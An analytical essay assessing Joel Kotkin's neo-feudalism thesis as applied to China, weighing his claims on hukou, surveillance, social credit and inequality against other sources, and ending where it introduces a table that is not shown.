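# Joel Kotkin on China as a model of neo-feudalism

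## Neo-feudalism and Kotkin's writing on China up to 2019

Joel Kotkin is an American writer on cities, demography and class, known in recent years for arguing that wealthy societies are moving back toward a kind of feudalism. (He is not the historian Stephen Kotkin.) He is Presidential Fellow in Urban Futures at Chapman University in Orange, California, according to Chapman University's page *Joel Kotkin*, and he runs the Urban Reform Institute, a research group in Houston. He grew up in New York, moved to California in 1971, and reported on Silicon Valley in the 1980s, when he also began traveling to China. His politics are hard to classify. In the Hoover Institution's interview *Joel Kotkin On America's Neo-Feudalism* (2022), he called himself more of a liberal and "not a libertarian at all", and described his book on the subject as "more Marxist than conservative". He had studied Marxism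 under the American socialist Michael Harrington, and he thinks Marx analyzed capitalism brilliantly but proposed terrible remedies. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, however, calls him a "conservative urban theorist" in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*.

### The class scheme and its medieval model

Neo-feudalism is Kotkin's name for a society of fixed classes, concentrated wealth and shrinking chances to rise. He set out the idea in full in *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020), basing its class structure on the three estates of prerevolutionary France. According to the publisher's summary of the 2023 paperback, the First Estate, once the clergy, is now the clerisy: the academics, journalists, officials and other experts who, in his view, justify the new order much as priests justified the old. The Second Estate, once the nobility, now consists of the oligarchs, who own or run the dominant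 technology and finance companies. Everyone else belongs to the Third Estate. In introducing the book on his website, Kotkin describes its upper part as the yeomanry, a declining middle class of small businesspeople, minor property owners and skilled workers. Below them is a growing class of new serfs, who have little property and little prospect of acquiring any.

Reviewers sometimes reverse the order of the top two estates. Kopp (2020), in *Kotkin, Neo-Feudalism*, makes the technology companies the First Estate and the clerisy the Second. The change makes little difference, because Kotkin treats the two as allies who attend the same schools and agree on most issues.

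Kotkin draws on Marc Bloch, the French historian who wrote *Feudal Society* (1940), for his idea of feudalism. Kopp reports that Kotkin takes four features from Bloch: a strongly hierarchical order, a web of personal obligations tying subordinates to superiors, closed classes or "castes", and a permanent serf-like status for most people. Bloch's own account, which Heller reproduces at length in *Marc Bloch on the Feudal Society*, does not fully match this list. Bloch called feudal society unequal "rather than" hierarchical, and thought the age too disorderly for strict castes to form. He also gave great weight to the weakness of the state, which the list omits. Authority broke up among countless petty chiefs, and too little money circulated to pay salaried officials. He stressed that the bond between lord and vassal was a contract that bound both sides. A lord who broke it lost his rights,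 and Bloch connected that idea with Magna Carta and the first parliaments.

This makes China an awkward example. Its party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it controls) is about as centralized as a government can be, and no migrant worker holds a contract that binds it. Quillette's 2020 review, *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism*, raises the same doubt about the West, since Kotkin seems to expect the state there to grow stronger. Bloch's account supports Kotkin more on economics. He described the "economic subjection of a host of humble folk to a few powerful men", and he allowed that societies outside Europe might pass through a phase similar enough to be called feudal. Kotkin's neo-feudalism therefore works better as a claim about class and mobility than as one about how power is organized, for which Bloch offers little support.

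Kotkin's oligarchs live off platforms and personal data as medieval lords lived off land. In *America's Drift toward Feudalism*, published in American Affairs in winter 2019, he compares the technology companies to the barbarian warriors who carved up Roman territory. He writes that they "seized the strategic digital territory" and now defend it ruthlessly. Their hold comes from the "natural monopolies" of web business. By his count, Google, Facebook and Microsoft control 80 to 90 percent of their key markets, which lets such firms squeeze suppliers and keep out rivals. People hand over personal information as a sort of rent in return for free services. They become, in the phrase Kopp picks out, "digital serfs", who live and work in a world of data and own none of it. Marriott (2025) still emphasised the shift from land to digital territory when he summed up the book for The Times.

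An obvious weakness of the comparison is that anyone can close an account, while a serf could not simply leave the manor. The analogy holds only to the extent that people have no alternative, so Kotkin's argument depends heavily on the market shares he cites.

### Rival and role model, 2017

Kotkin's early essays on China mostly do not use this framework. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in November 2017, Kotkin (2017) compared him with Xi Jinping in *Trump in China and the Limits of Authoritarianism*, written for the Orange County Register, a California newspaper. Trump was fighting the media, the universities, the corporate establishment and his own party. Xi had gathered more power than any Chinese leader since Mao, and Kotkin thought that using it subtly made him stronger. Kotkin saw no large propaganda posters on the streets of Beijing. At a Peking University forum the week before,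 few scholars had openly challenged the system, though the hosts allowed some debate. He called this "soft authoritarianism", at least for anyone who was not an open dissident, and distinguished it from the cruder oppression of the Soviet Union, North Korea or Cuba.

Kotkin worried about the Chinese system's admirers abroad. Chinese media were promoting it as a global "role model", and he wrote that American intellectuals have a long-standing weakness for "enlightened" autocrats and strong bureaucracies. They had admired imperial Germany, then the Soviet Union and even fascist Italy, then Japan in the 1980s and a united Europe in the 1990s. All of these models fell behind the United States. Kotkin thought China might prove harder to beat because its economy was about to overtake America's in total size, its educated population was growing, and it had lifted more people out of poverty, faster,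 than any regime in history.

Kotkin's earlier writing treats China as both a rival and a temptation. His evidence amounts to a visitor's impressions and some historical parallels, and the parallels somewhat weaken his case for alarm. His tone was mild at first, but after the American midterm elections of November 2018 he wrote in *The Middle Kingdom and the U.S. Economy* that a cult of personality loomed over the country, of a kind he had not seen in more than three decades of visits.

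### The smart city and the police state, 2018

China's role in Kotkin's writing changed with *From Disruption to Dystopia* (2018), published in the Daily Beast, an American news site. The article mainly discussed technology companies that wanted to build cities, and its main example was Quayside, 12 undeveloped acres in Toronto. Sidewalk, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, wanted to create a neighborhood there "built from the internet up". Sensors in the buildings and streets would record water use, air quality and residents' movements, and the operator would use the data to run energy, transport and other systems.

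Kotkin objects that the operator collects whatever data it can, because all of it may be worth something. Residents cannot really refuse, since the sensors are in the street. David Murakami Wood, who studies urban surveillance at Queen's University in Canada, told an interviewer that consent "goes out the window straight away". In Kotkin's account, the company then feeds the data to its advertising business and sells what it has learned to other cities. City managers end up using the data to justify their decisions and stop asking the voters.

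He connects this to his older complaint about housing. He argues that technology companies favor dense building and small apartments near their offices, so their workers rent for life, put off having families and become "a new class of urban serfs". As evidence, he cites figures showing that young workers in San Francisco spent upward of 45 percent of their income on rent, compared with about 30 percent in Dallas or Houston.

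Kotkin turned to China late in the piece, as a "real-life laboratory for surveillance". In the west of the country, which has a large Muslim population, the authorities were testing a facial-recognition system that raised an alert when a targeted person went more than 300 meters from home or work. They were also working on biometric records, smartphone scanners, voice analysis and compulsory satellite tracking of vehicles. Kotkin wrote that technology giants were already selling equipment and software for this purpose, but he didn't name any. He then grouped China, where the government had put surveillance into practice, with Silicon Valley, where it was already happening, and Toronto, where a company had proposed it. He saw all three as pointing toward what the scholar David Lyon calls a "surveillance society", with China as a preview.

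The comparison is fair for the tools but leaves out a good deal about the systems. Sidewalk wanted data to run a district and make money, while the police in western China wanted to know where particular people were and could lock them up. Kotkin gives no example of a resident's data going from a Western smart city to the police, and he grants that Canadians may be able to object, while people in China are less likely to. He proposed antitrust enforcement and tougher, European-style rules, which only make sense where the government is separate from the companies and has to listen to voters. Sidewalk abandoned the Toronto project in May 2020.

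### Migrants, hukou and surveillance, 2019

Kotkin's fullest early writing on China is about its cities. He wrote about them at least as early as 2014, in the Forbes column *The Unrest In Hong Kong And China's Bigger Urban Crisis*, and returned to them at length in the spring of 2019 with *China's Urban Crisis* in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. He acknowledges China's achievement, noting that the share of people living in cities rose from 19 percent in 1979 to nearly 60 percent, and that output per person was 41 times higher in America than in China in 1980 but only 3.5 times higher by 2017. But he calls the cities "a cautionary tale", and the problems he describes begin with residence permits.

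The hukou, China's household registration permit, ties a person's access to public services to the place where they are registered. A net 250 million people left the countryside for urban jobs after 1979, many without an urban hukou. Those without one often go without schooling, health care and most kinds of insurance. Barely one in four has any injury insurance, though they do many of the most dangerous jobs in factories and construction. Kotkin cites the author Li Sun on people working 60-hour weeks for barely $63. He reports that rural households are 63 percent poorer than urban ones in China, compared with 4 percent in America, and that nearly all of the Chinese middle class holds an urban hukou.

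This is his strongest material for calling China feudal, because the state itself records the line between the classes in a register. He quotes the scholar Salvatore Babones, who saw the exclusion of migrants as "in danger of ossifying" into something like a permanent caste system. Within weeks, Kotkin (2019) described the change as already under way, writing in *America Can't Ignore the Economic Threat of a Rising China* that China "is now developing" such a system, which favored the very rich and a "government-funded clerisy". The column applies his class vocabulary to China with hardly any argument that it fits. In his account of America, the clerisy lends its authority to private wealth, whereas a Chinese professor on the state payroll answers to the government.

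Kotkin's account of the top of Chinese society relies on one statistic, which he attributes to the Australian political scientist David Goodman, that 90 percent of China's millionaires are children of high-ranking officials. He used the figure in the City Journal essay and in his column on Trump and Xi, both times without giving a year or defining "millionaire". It is best treated as a secondhand report of Goodman's claim.

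The evictions he describes are better supported. Kotkin writes that the authorities had declared Beijing and Shanghai "full", that the poor were being pushed out, and that some clearances had each displaced more than 100,000 people. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine, a fire killed at least 19 people in a building for migrant workers, and the Beijing government responded with a 40-day campaign to demolish "unsafe" buildings. The fire broke out on November 18, 2017, days after Kotkin's column on soft authoritarianism.

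Kotkin expected surveillance to grow as these tensions did. He repeats the passage about the 300-meter alarm from the Daily Beast piece almost word for word, and now also mentions internment camps. He adds a forecast of more than 400 million street cameras by 2020, experimental devices that monitor workers' brains, and a plan to give every citizen a "social ranking" covering anything from creditworthiness to political reliability. To describe the years ahead, he draws on fiction, including Hao Jingfang's story *Folding Beijing*, in which the elite, the middle ranks and the poor live in separate cities.

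Some of the essay has little to do with feudalism. Kotkin has long preferred suburbs and single-family houses, and he blames very low birth rates in Beijing and Shanghai partly on density and housing prices. In the accompanying podcast, City Journal (2019), he says the same of Hong Kong and Taiwan, so the party-state is unlikely to be the cause. He also traces Communist central control to China's "feudal era", when mandarins told townspeople when to wake, work and sleep. This describes a strong bureaucratic state, which is close to the opposite of what Bloch meant by feudalism.

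Some details in the podcast complicate the caste picture. Kotkin knew attorneys in Beijing who had no residency there and paid for private schools and private doctors, and he said it was "not so terrible" for them. Money can evidently buy a way around much of the hukou. He agreed that a peasant's life was "certainly" better than 50 years earlier, but rated the same peasant's chances of reaching the middle class as "pretty limited". When the interviewer asked where China was headed, he replied, "are we headed in China's direction?" He said he had just finished a book on the return of feudalism, which came out a year later, and he explicitly connected that subject to China. He thought the problem was global but worse in China, where it was "married to an authoritarian state".

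In his newspaper columns from the same months, Kotkin treats China as an opponent in a weak position. The column on Trump and Xi lists slowing growth, debt tied to property speculation, restless migrants, surplus graduates and a shrinking workforce, and urges leaders of both American parties to press their advantage. The May 2019 column repeats this advice but ends by warning that an unchecked China would bring on "a new authoritarian Dark Ages". The warning is compatible with his account of China's weakness, since he thought American leaders should act while China was weak. But the columns leave a reader unsure whether the Chinese system works, and might therefore spread, or is breaking down.

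### An American thesis

In the American Affairs essay, published about half a year before the book, Kotkin argues for neo-feudalism entirely from American evidence. About 90 percent of Americans born in 1940 grew up to earn more than their parents, but only half of those born in the 1980s did. The richest 400 Americans have more wealth than 185 million of their fellow citizens combined. Homeownership among people aged 25 to 34 fell from 45.4 percent in 2000 to 37 percent in 2016. His detailed example is Silicon Valley, where some 76,000 millionaires and billionaires live in two counties and nearly 30 percent of residents receive public or private assistance. Kotkin writes much less about China here than in the book. The essay's only sentence on China describes the country as the home of nine of the world's top twenty technology firms and the only challenger to the American ones. Kotkin does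 not mention the hukou or Chinese surveillance.

The omission fits his account of the causes. In New Geography's *Joel Kotkin Q&A on 'The Coming of Neo-Feudalism'*, he dates the trouble to the 1970s, when wealth in the West began to concentrate and income growth nearly stopped for most people. He names China among the countries where liberal capitalism had raised living standards. China's boom began at the end of that decade. He describes an American yeomanry that is losing the property and prospects its parents had. Most of China's migrants never had these, and they were getting richer during the years in which he says the West went backward.

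## China in The Coming of Neo-Feudalism, 2020

In *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism*, Kotkin extended his American thesis to the rest of the world, and he discusses China at length in three of the book's 21 chapters. In chapter 3 he presents it as the authoritarian rival to liberal capitalism. Chapter 13 covers migrant workers, whom he counts among the new serfs, and chapter 18 covers surveillance in cities.

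### Capitalism under the party

Kotkin regards China's system, which the Chinese Communist Party calls "socialism with Chinese characteristics", as capitalism plus authoritarian command. People can start companies and get very rich, but under a large central government that enforces an ideology, censors the media and watches the population. In his Hoover Institution interview two years later, he said that the very rich in China hold power "at the sufferance of the cadres", meaning party officials.

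Xiao (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, describes how officials control internet companies. They call in the managers, point out violations and tell them what to change. A company that doesn't comply can be fined or lose its license. Officials held 820 of these meetings in 2015 and 2,003 in 2017. Xiao also describes a tacit bargain in which the big companies share users' data with the state and can then expand with little interference.

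All this fits Kotkin's description of the Chinese system well but his class scheme rather badly. His American oligarchs seized their territory and set the rules there, whereas Chinese internet billionaires answer to the state.

### Beyond the ring road

Chapter 13, "Beyond the Ring Road", takes its title from the highways that circle Beijing. In his 2019 essay for City Journal, Kotkin described improvised shacks, dusty streets, animals lying in the midday sun and men lining up outside a brothel beyond the fifth ring road, a scene that reminded him of China 40 years earlier. In a passage of the book quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, he places China's migrant workers in a global trend of "diminishing opportunities and declining incomes" for the working class.

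"Declining incomes" is wrong for China. In City Journal's podcast *China's Urban Future* (2019), Kotkin said that Chinese wages had risen and that the country had become expensive. The migrants' problem is their legal standing, as the fire that preceded Beijing's 2017 clearances illustrates. According to CECC's *Campaign of Forced Evictions in Beijing*, published by a US commission that monitors human rights in China, 17 of the 19 people who died were migrants and eight were children. The commission concluded that the evictions broke Chinese law and international standards. So migrants had some legal rights, but city officials ignored those rights.

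Kotkin's figure for the rural-urban gap matches data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which put rural disposable income per person about 63 percent below the urban level in 2018. But the gap has been narrowing, while his thesis implies that it should widen. Average rural income was more than two-thirds below the urban average around 2012 and about 57 percent below it in 2024. The gap is still far larger than the 4 percent he gives for America.

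Kotkin's best evidence for a closed class concerns children. In the City Journal essay he cites the researcher Li Sun's estimate that migrants have left some 60 million children behind in the countryside. Scott Rozelle of Stanford found that most of these children were sick or malnourished, and that up to two-thirds had some combination of anemia, worms and uncorrected poor eyesight. Rozelle predicted that more than half of the toddlers would never reach an IQ above 90. This is a forecast and doesn't measure adults, but it suggests how the hukou could pass poverty from one generation to the next. Parents who can't get their children into a city school leave them in villages, where bad health holds them back.

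### Wealth at the top

Early in the book, Kotkin writes that in "avowedly socialist China" the top 1 percent hold about a third of the country's wealth and roughly 1,300 people hold about 20 percent. The economist Arnold Kling quotes both figures in his review for Econlib, an online economics library.

The first figure is about right. The World Inequality Report 2022 put the top 1 percent's share at about 30 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States. By this measure, though, the United States is closer to neo-feudalism than China is.

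Income was less equally distributed in China than in the United States, even after China's Gini coefficient fell from a peak of 0.49 in 2008 to 0.47. The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Brazil's was higher still, so Kotkin overstated China's inequality when he wrote in City Journal that it had become less equal than Brazil.

The claim about 1,300 people can't be right. Each would own about 215,000 times as much as the average person in China. Credit Suisse estimated Chinese household wealth at about $64 trillion in 2019, so each of the 1,300 would have needed nearly $10 billion, but Forbes counted fewer than 400 people in mainland China with even $1 billion in 2020. Casey Chalk's review in the University Bookman gives the number as 300, which would require over four times as much wealth per person, so neither version is reliable.

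### Cameras and Xinjiang

Chapter 18, "The Totalitarian Urban Future", closes the book's part on cities. According to Chalk, Kotkin writes that the Chinese government uses artificial intelligence to regulate society and public opinion, applies the same systems to hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs (a largely Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang), and sells its surveillance tools to other countries. In *Chinese Science Fiction's Disaster Dystopias*, published in Quillette in August 2020, Kotkin repeated his forecast of over 400 million street cameras by the end of 2020 and added that the regime aimed to collect DNA from every resident of Xinjiang.

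His camera figure is, if anything, low. Xiao gives 176 million cameras in 2017 and plans for 626 million by 2020. Both men were repeating forecasts, and the number of cameras shows little about what the police can do with the footage. The government's Sharp Eyes program is a better guide to that. It began in 2015 and aimed to cover "100 percent" of certain kinds of public space by 2020, with facial recognition and a database that would let officials compare footage nationwide.

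Kotkin is close to right about DNA. Guidelines from 2017 required samples from Xinjiang residents aged 12 to 65, with no age limits for people the authorities considered a danger to stability or for their families. According to Xiao, officials attach the biometric data to a person's hukou, so the requirement also applies to people registered in Xinjiang who live elsewhere in mainland China. Police outside Xinjiang may also demand DNA from groups they regard as high-risk, including migrant workers. This links chapters 13 and 18 more strongly than Kotkin's own essays do.

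Even so, the harshest treatment follows ethnicity rather than class, and even a poor Han Chinese migrant is safer from it than a Uyghur. *The Mandarin in the Machine*, a Journal of Democracy review of the book *Surveillance State*, contrasts two uses of the same technology. Uyghurs disappear into "reeducation" camps, some after nighttime raids and most after an order to report to the local police station. Well-off residents of Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou also live under sensors, but the party tries to provide them with convenience.

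Kotkin expected the methods to spread, and some did. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, discussed below, mentions railway police in the central province of Henan who wore facial-recognition glasses to pick out suspects during the 2018 spring festival. Liyanage (2024), in *Tyranny of City Brain*, treats mass AI surveillance as part of a wider plan for smart cities and warns that China could export it anywhere. This is good evidence for Kotkin's view that surveillance tools spread, but much weaker evidence that ordinary Chinese cities will come to resemble Xinjiang.

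### Social credit

Because Western accounts of Chinese surveillance often center on the social credit system, readers can easily attribute more to Kotkin on this subject than he wrote. In 2019 he used the phrase "social ranking". When the host of the City Journal podcast mentioned social credit scores that keep people off trains, Kotkin spoke generally about the surveillance society and did not discuss the scores. Chalk, paraphrasing the book in a review, writes that the Chinese state monitors citizens' "social capital" and, through it, their access to goods and services.

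The actual system was a collection of separate schemes rather than one ranking. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a plan for a nationwide system by 2020. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, describes the situation in 2018. Over 30 local governments were running pilots, each with its own scoring method and uses for the scores. Separately, government departments pooled their data in blacklists, which restricted people who had broken specific laws or failed to meet legal obligations. The technology company Alibaba ran Sesame Credit, a private scheme that gave perks to customers with high scores. The police in Xinjiang had another system, which labeled residents "safe" or "unsafe". Journalists tended to treat all of these as one system. China still had no single national score when the 2020 deadline passed.

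Xiao reports that by mid-2018 the authorities had limited airline ticket purchases for more than 11 million people and high-speed rail ticket purchases for 4.25 million. He attributes this to poor scores, but his examples (unpaid taxes, debts and traffic fines) sound more like grounds for the blacklists. He adds that people might not be told they were on a list and had no easy way to appeal. Kotkin was wrong to imagine one ranking for everybody, but right that the party-state was joining up its records and using them to control what people could do.

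### Folding Beijing

The Quillette essay is mostly about fiction. Kotkin argues that when a government controls the media and intimidates academics, novelists may be the best guide to what people think. He had tried out this idea in a March 2019 newspaper column, *Chinese Sci-Fi Writers Give Us A Glimpse Into China’s Dystopian Present* (Kotkin, 2019). There he goes much further, writing that these authors reflect "not party orthodoxy but the most likely future".

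Kotkin has many gloomy Chinese stories to draw on. In Ma Boyong's "City of Silence", the authorities allow only "healthy words" online, and the list shrinks until the capital falls silent. Han Song imagines a whole society living on an airplane, where a soft curtain, "as impenetrable as iron", closes off first class. In Chen Qiufan's "Year of the Rat", a graduate with no better prospects hunts genetically altered rats.

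Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing" is the most useful to Kotkin because it gives figures for its class structure. Of the city's 80 million people, 5 million (about 6 percent) live in luxury in First Space, 25 million live comfortably in Second Space, and 50 million (about 63 percent) live in Third Space, many of them recycling the others' waste. The city physically folds so that the three groups can share one site, each awake while the others sleep. In every 48 hours, First Space gets 24 hours, Second Space gets 16, and Third Space gets eight, all at night. The hero, Lao Dao, is a waste worker who smuggles himself into the other spaces as a messenger to earn his daughter's kindergarten fees.

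The story's system clearly resembles the hukou, including the school fees. But it doesn't describe feudalism very well, because medieval lords lived off the work of their serfs, while Hao's rulers barely need the people of Third Space. Machines could do the recycling, but the city's leaders hold them back because millions of people would then have nothing to do. The leaders also ration Third Space's waking hours to keep its people out of the way. Her underclass is closer to the population Kotkin described in his 2018 essay on smart cities, who would live on state support once machines had taken their jobs.

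A story like this is decent evidence of what a Chinese writer finds plausible and what troubles her. It can also make an injustice more vivid than a table of incomes can. But Hao made up her figures of 5, 25 and 50 million, and fiction can't show how many people are stuck at the bottom of the real Beijing or whether their chances are getting worse. Kotkin's choice of authors is also a problem, because two of them can't tell him much about what people inside China are thinking. Ma Jian, whose novel *China Dream* opens the Quillette essay, lives in London, and Maggie Shen King, whose *An Excess Male* he discusses in the 2019 column, writes in English and lives in California.

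The fiction may also have affected his reporting. In City Journal he had mentioned experimental brain monitors without describing them as implants, but his science fiction column from the same spring referred to plans "to implant workers' brains with monitors".

### Whether the word "feudal" fits

Kling found the book's thesis persuasive on the whole, but he complained that its many footnotes make it look more scholarly than it is, because they often cite the "rhetorical flourishes" of journalists and commentators. This matters for Kotkin's treatment of the caste system, because in the Quillette essay he turned Salvatore Babones's warning about such a system into a flat statement and credited it to "one observer".

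Kopp raises a different objection, that he can't tell whether Kotkin thinks feudalism ended and is now coming back or never went away. In China, it seems to have survived. ChinaFile's *One Country, Two Societies* carries the publisher's summary of a collection of essays on rural-urban inequality, written in language as strong as Kotkin's. According to the summary, the communist revolution created "a rural order akin to serfdom" that effectively bound 80 percent of the population to the land, and China is still divided into rural and urban "castes". These specialists support Kotkin, but they date the serfdom to the decades before the reforms of 1978. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have left the land for the cities. Rural China has therefore been moving away from serfdom, contrary to the "coming" in Kotkin's title.

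Morozov separates two definitions of feudalism that writers on neo-feudalism tend to blur. Marxists define it as an economic system in which peasants have their own tools and access to common land, and the lord takes part of what they produce by threatening force. Most other historians see it as a political system in which private powers rule and people live in fear of them.

China has a little of the economic version of feudalism. Migrants in a phone factory work for wages, as in ordinary capitalism, but the law as well as the market keeps those wages low and makes the workers easy to evict. According to Jacobin's *China’s Hukou System Is Stubbornly Resistant to Reform* (2026), the hukou gave rural people collective property rights in the countryside, while city people got better services. Those rights at least loosely resemble a peasant's share in the common land.

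The political version fits China much worse, because the power that Chinese citizens have reason to fear is the state's. The hukou is a partial exception. Prefecture-level police administer it, Jacobin notes, and the central government has limited control over how each locality treats outsiders. A migrant's rights therefore vary from city to city, somewhat as a medieval traveler's did. Still, the local police are officials of a single party-state, and no one owns a prefecture as private property.

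Cities are another difficulty for Kotkin's analogy. Bradford Littlejohn, in American Reformer's *The Specter of a New Serfdom* (2022), calls the book's medieval comparisons superficial and often strained. Kotkin treats the wealth of "superstar cities" such as New York and Shanghai as part of a feudal geography, but Littlejohn replies that the concentration of money and people in big cities is among the least medieval features of modern life. In City Journal, Kotkin himself cited the sociologist Max Weber's observation that Chinese cities, unlike Western ones, never won control over their own affairs. If so, China lacked one of the main counterweights to feudal power in Europe, and its cities' history differs from the one his analogy draws on.

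Monopoly is also a simpler explanation for the oligarchs than feudalism. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026), an article in the journal Capital & Class, argues that the AI boom is an expression of "monopoly-finance capitalism", roughly an economy that a few giant companies and financial institutions dominate, rather than a transition to "techno-feudalism". Kotkin's evidence about technology companies consists largely of market shares, which fit this account at least as well as his own. But the article is about AI investment, and monopoly doesn't explain why a child born in a village can't go to school in Beijing.

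Kotkin's best defense is that his subject is class and mobility. He says the new feudalism will have no knights or vassals. A central government can keep people in their places as well as a baron could, and probably better if it has a national register. Morozov leaves room for such a claim in his discussion of "re-feudalization", the return of particular feudal patterns in an otherwise modern society. He considers this idea weaker than full neo-feudalism but clearer. Kotkin could adopt it and keep nearly all of his material on the hukou.

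He would then have to show that moving between classes is becoming harder. The health of the left-behind children suggests that it might be, while rising wages and the narrowing gap between city and countryside suggest the opposite. Kotkin's view seems to have been less settled than the language of caste implies. In the 2022 Hoover Institution interview he said that upward mobility in China was "beginning to fade", so two years after the book he still thought some remained.

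## The argument that America is becoming more like China, 2021–2022

In his book, Kotkin had presented China as the rival of liberal capitalism. A year later, in *The Rise of Corporate-State Tyranny* (2021), he argued that the two systems were growing alike, a process he called convergence. He wrote the long essay for the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank in California. Adapting the Chinese Communist Party's slogan, he writes that American business increasingly embraces "Chinese capitalism with American characteristics".

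Kotkin means a corporate state, in which large companies keep their profits and enforce an official ideology. The party sets that ideology in China, and he thinks an alliance of big companies, Wall Street and progressives in government and the media sets it in America.

### Market power, ideology and information

Kotkin begins with market concentration, citing a study in the Review of Finance which found that three-quarters of American industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s. The four largest banks raised their share of insured deposit funding from 15 percent in 1984 to 44 percent in 2018. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made up 20 percent of the stock market's value. He writes that "a handful of giant corporations" accounted for nearly 40 percent of the Standard and Poor's index, but the article he cites is about technology's influence on the market,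 so that figure probably covers the whole technology sector.

Kotkin's argument that America is coming to resemble China rests more on the loss of counterweights to large companies than on economic concentration itself. He points out that three companies sold 93 percent of America's cars in 1960, in an economy that he thinks worked for most people. But those companies had to deal with regulators, a powerful labor movement and a mass of small shareholders. Households held 90 percent of corporate equity then and hold barely a third now, and few technology workers belong to unions. In the Hoover Institution interview of May 2022, he gave the general rule behind his argument, that any small group with control over things will become autocratic "because that's the nature of humanity".

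Kotkin also argues that these companies enforce an ideology. He points to stakeholder capitalism, the doctrine that companies owe something to society as well as to shareholders, and to the "Great Reset", a program that Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum launched during the pandemic. He says both commit companies to progressive positions on race, gender and climate, and that employees who dissent risk their careers. Yet he also quotes the head of a San Francisco Bay Area business group, who said that many technology executives are "scared of their own employees". Chinese executives, by contrast, have to worry about the party. Kotkin concedes that the American pattern looks more like the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s, when young radicals hounded their elders for ideological impurity, than like present-day China.

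Kotkin's examples of information control come from the months around the 2020 election. Twitter and Facebook restricted a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop and later suspended Donald Trump's accounts, and several companies cut off Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. In each case a few companies decided what millions of people could read. But they were silencing a sitting president, which no Chinese company could do to Xi Jinping. Kotkin's argument depends on the companies' ties to the incoming Democrats. He notes that Biden outraised Trump by at least five to one among financial firms, communications companies and lawyers.

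### Mussolini instead of Marx

Kotkin thinks these trends descend from Italian fascism, not from Marxism as their critics often say, because a Marxist state takes factories away from their owners and Mussolini let the owners keep them. Mussolini wanted the state to be "the moving center of economic life", and he used industrialists to build infrastructure, equip the military and fight the unions. The industrialists' association welcomed the labor peace and the public works, and in exchange its members gave what Mussolini called "formal adherence to the regime". Kotkin sees the same bargain in China, where he counts a hundred billionaires in the national legislature.

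Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, scholars of Chinese political economy, found the comparison with fascism partly right in *The State and Capitalism in China* (2023). Fascist governments and China's party-state today both care more about controlling companies than owning them, and put national political goals first. But the fascists opposed socialism and rejected the order they replaced, whereas China's rulers still profess socialism and have reformed a system their own party built. Mass mobilization is also much more limited in China. The fascist states aimed at self-sufficiency, while China has been the world's largest exporter since 2009.

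The party's methods also owe a good deal to communism. Lenin explains its organization better than Mussolini does, though Mussolini is a reasonable guide to its bargain with the owners. The party works partly through cells, which are branches inside companies and other organizations. Early party constitutions required a cell in any unit with more than three members, according to Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022). Officials enforced the rule lightly until Xi revived it, and by 2018 about 73 percent of companies outside the state sector had a cell.

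The comparison fits America less well. The state controls private capital in present-day China, as it did in fascist Italy, but Kotkin describes almost the reverse in America, where companies fund the politicians and decide what people read. He also concedes that the aims differ, since fascist governments wanted growth, as China's Communist Party does, while he thinks much of the American corporate elite now sees growth as an obstacle to its environmental and social goals.

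### Three routes to the West

Kotkin describes three ways in which Chinese methods could reach America. One is through American companies, which he writes already help China with surveillance and propaganda tools and "could employ them here, albeit without government control". He cites press reports from 2017 to 2019 about American companies' work for China. The reports show that the companies have the skills, but not that they plan to use them in the same way at home.

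Kotkin also thinks that American companies imitate Chinese controls when they remove posts, books and whole websites. He points to a resemblance but gives no evidence of copying. The companies had many reasons of their own to police speech, including Russian interference in the 2016 election, harassment, child sexual exploitation and pressure from Congress.

Finally, Kotkin points to praise of China by prominent Westerners. He cites Michael Bloomberg, who said that Xi was "not a dictator", and Apple's Tim Cook, who spoke warmly of a "common future in cyberspace" with China. He then claims more broadly that for "increasing numbers of prominent liberal legal scholars" Chinese repression is "more of a role model than a cautionary tale". His only source for this claim is *Internet Speech Will Never Go Back to Normal*, an article in The Atlantic by two law professors, Goldsmith and Woods (2020).

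The article does make a startling claim about freedom versus control of the internet: "China was largely right and the United States was largely wrong." The next sentence calls significant monitoring and speech control "inevitable" and says governments "must play a large role" in them. Most of the article, though, describes what American companies and governments were already doing. It calls civil-rights groups' fears of lasting surveillance "real worries", and it ends by asking how America's constitutional culture will adjust.

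Four days later, Goldsmith and Woods (2020) replied to their critics in *COVID-19, Speech and Surveillance*. They wrote that they did not "remotely endorse" Chinese-style censorship and had offered a description and a prediction. They admitted that the sentence about China could mislead when read in isolation. Goldsmith (2022) later explained in *I Have Not ‘Called for Chinese-Style Censorship of the Internet’* that China had been right that digital harms exist and need to be addressed, though it addressed them for very different ends. The legal commentator Jonathan Turley (2022) was not persuaded. He argued in *“China Was Right”?* that the whole premise of the original article was a warning against returning to the freer speech of the years before the pandemic.

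Turley has a point about "must", which goes further than a prediction. But wanting government to have a role in regulating the internet is very different from taking Chinese repression as a model, and the professors had rejected that reading a year before Kotkin's essay appeared. "Liberal" is also a strange label for Jack Goldsmith, who served in George W. Bush's Justice Department and is a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

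Kotkin would have done better to use the article as evidence. Goldsmith and Woods write that American surveillance and speech control "already show many similarities" to those of authoritarian states, which is close to Kotkin's thesis. They report that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, had video-sharing partnerships with more than 400 law-enforcement agencies. More than 600 agencies used Clearview AI, which matches a face against billions of pictures taken from websites. These examples are much more direct evidence about America than sales of equipment to China.

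Kotkin's essay only briefly mentions a more direct Chinese influence on Western speech. Pearson and colleagues list more than two dozen cases since 2017 in which China pressed foreign companies over "political errors". Mercedes-Benz apologized for quoting the Dalai Lama on Instagram, and Audi apologized for a map without Taiwan that it had shown in Germany. In these cases the party-state influenced what Western companies said outside China without anyone in the West having to admire or imitate it.

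### The differences he concedes

Kotkin does not claim the two systems are the same. The table lists the main contrasts he draws in the essay and the Hoover Institution interview.

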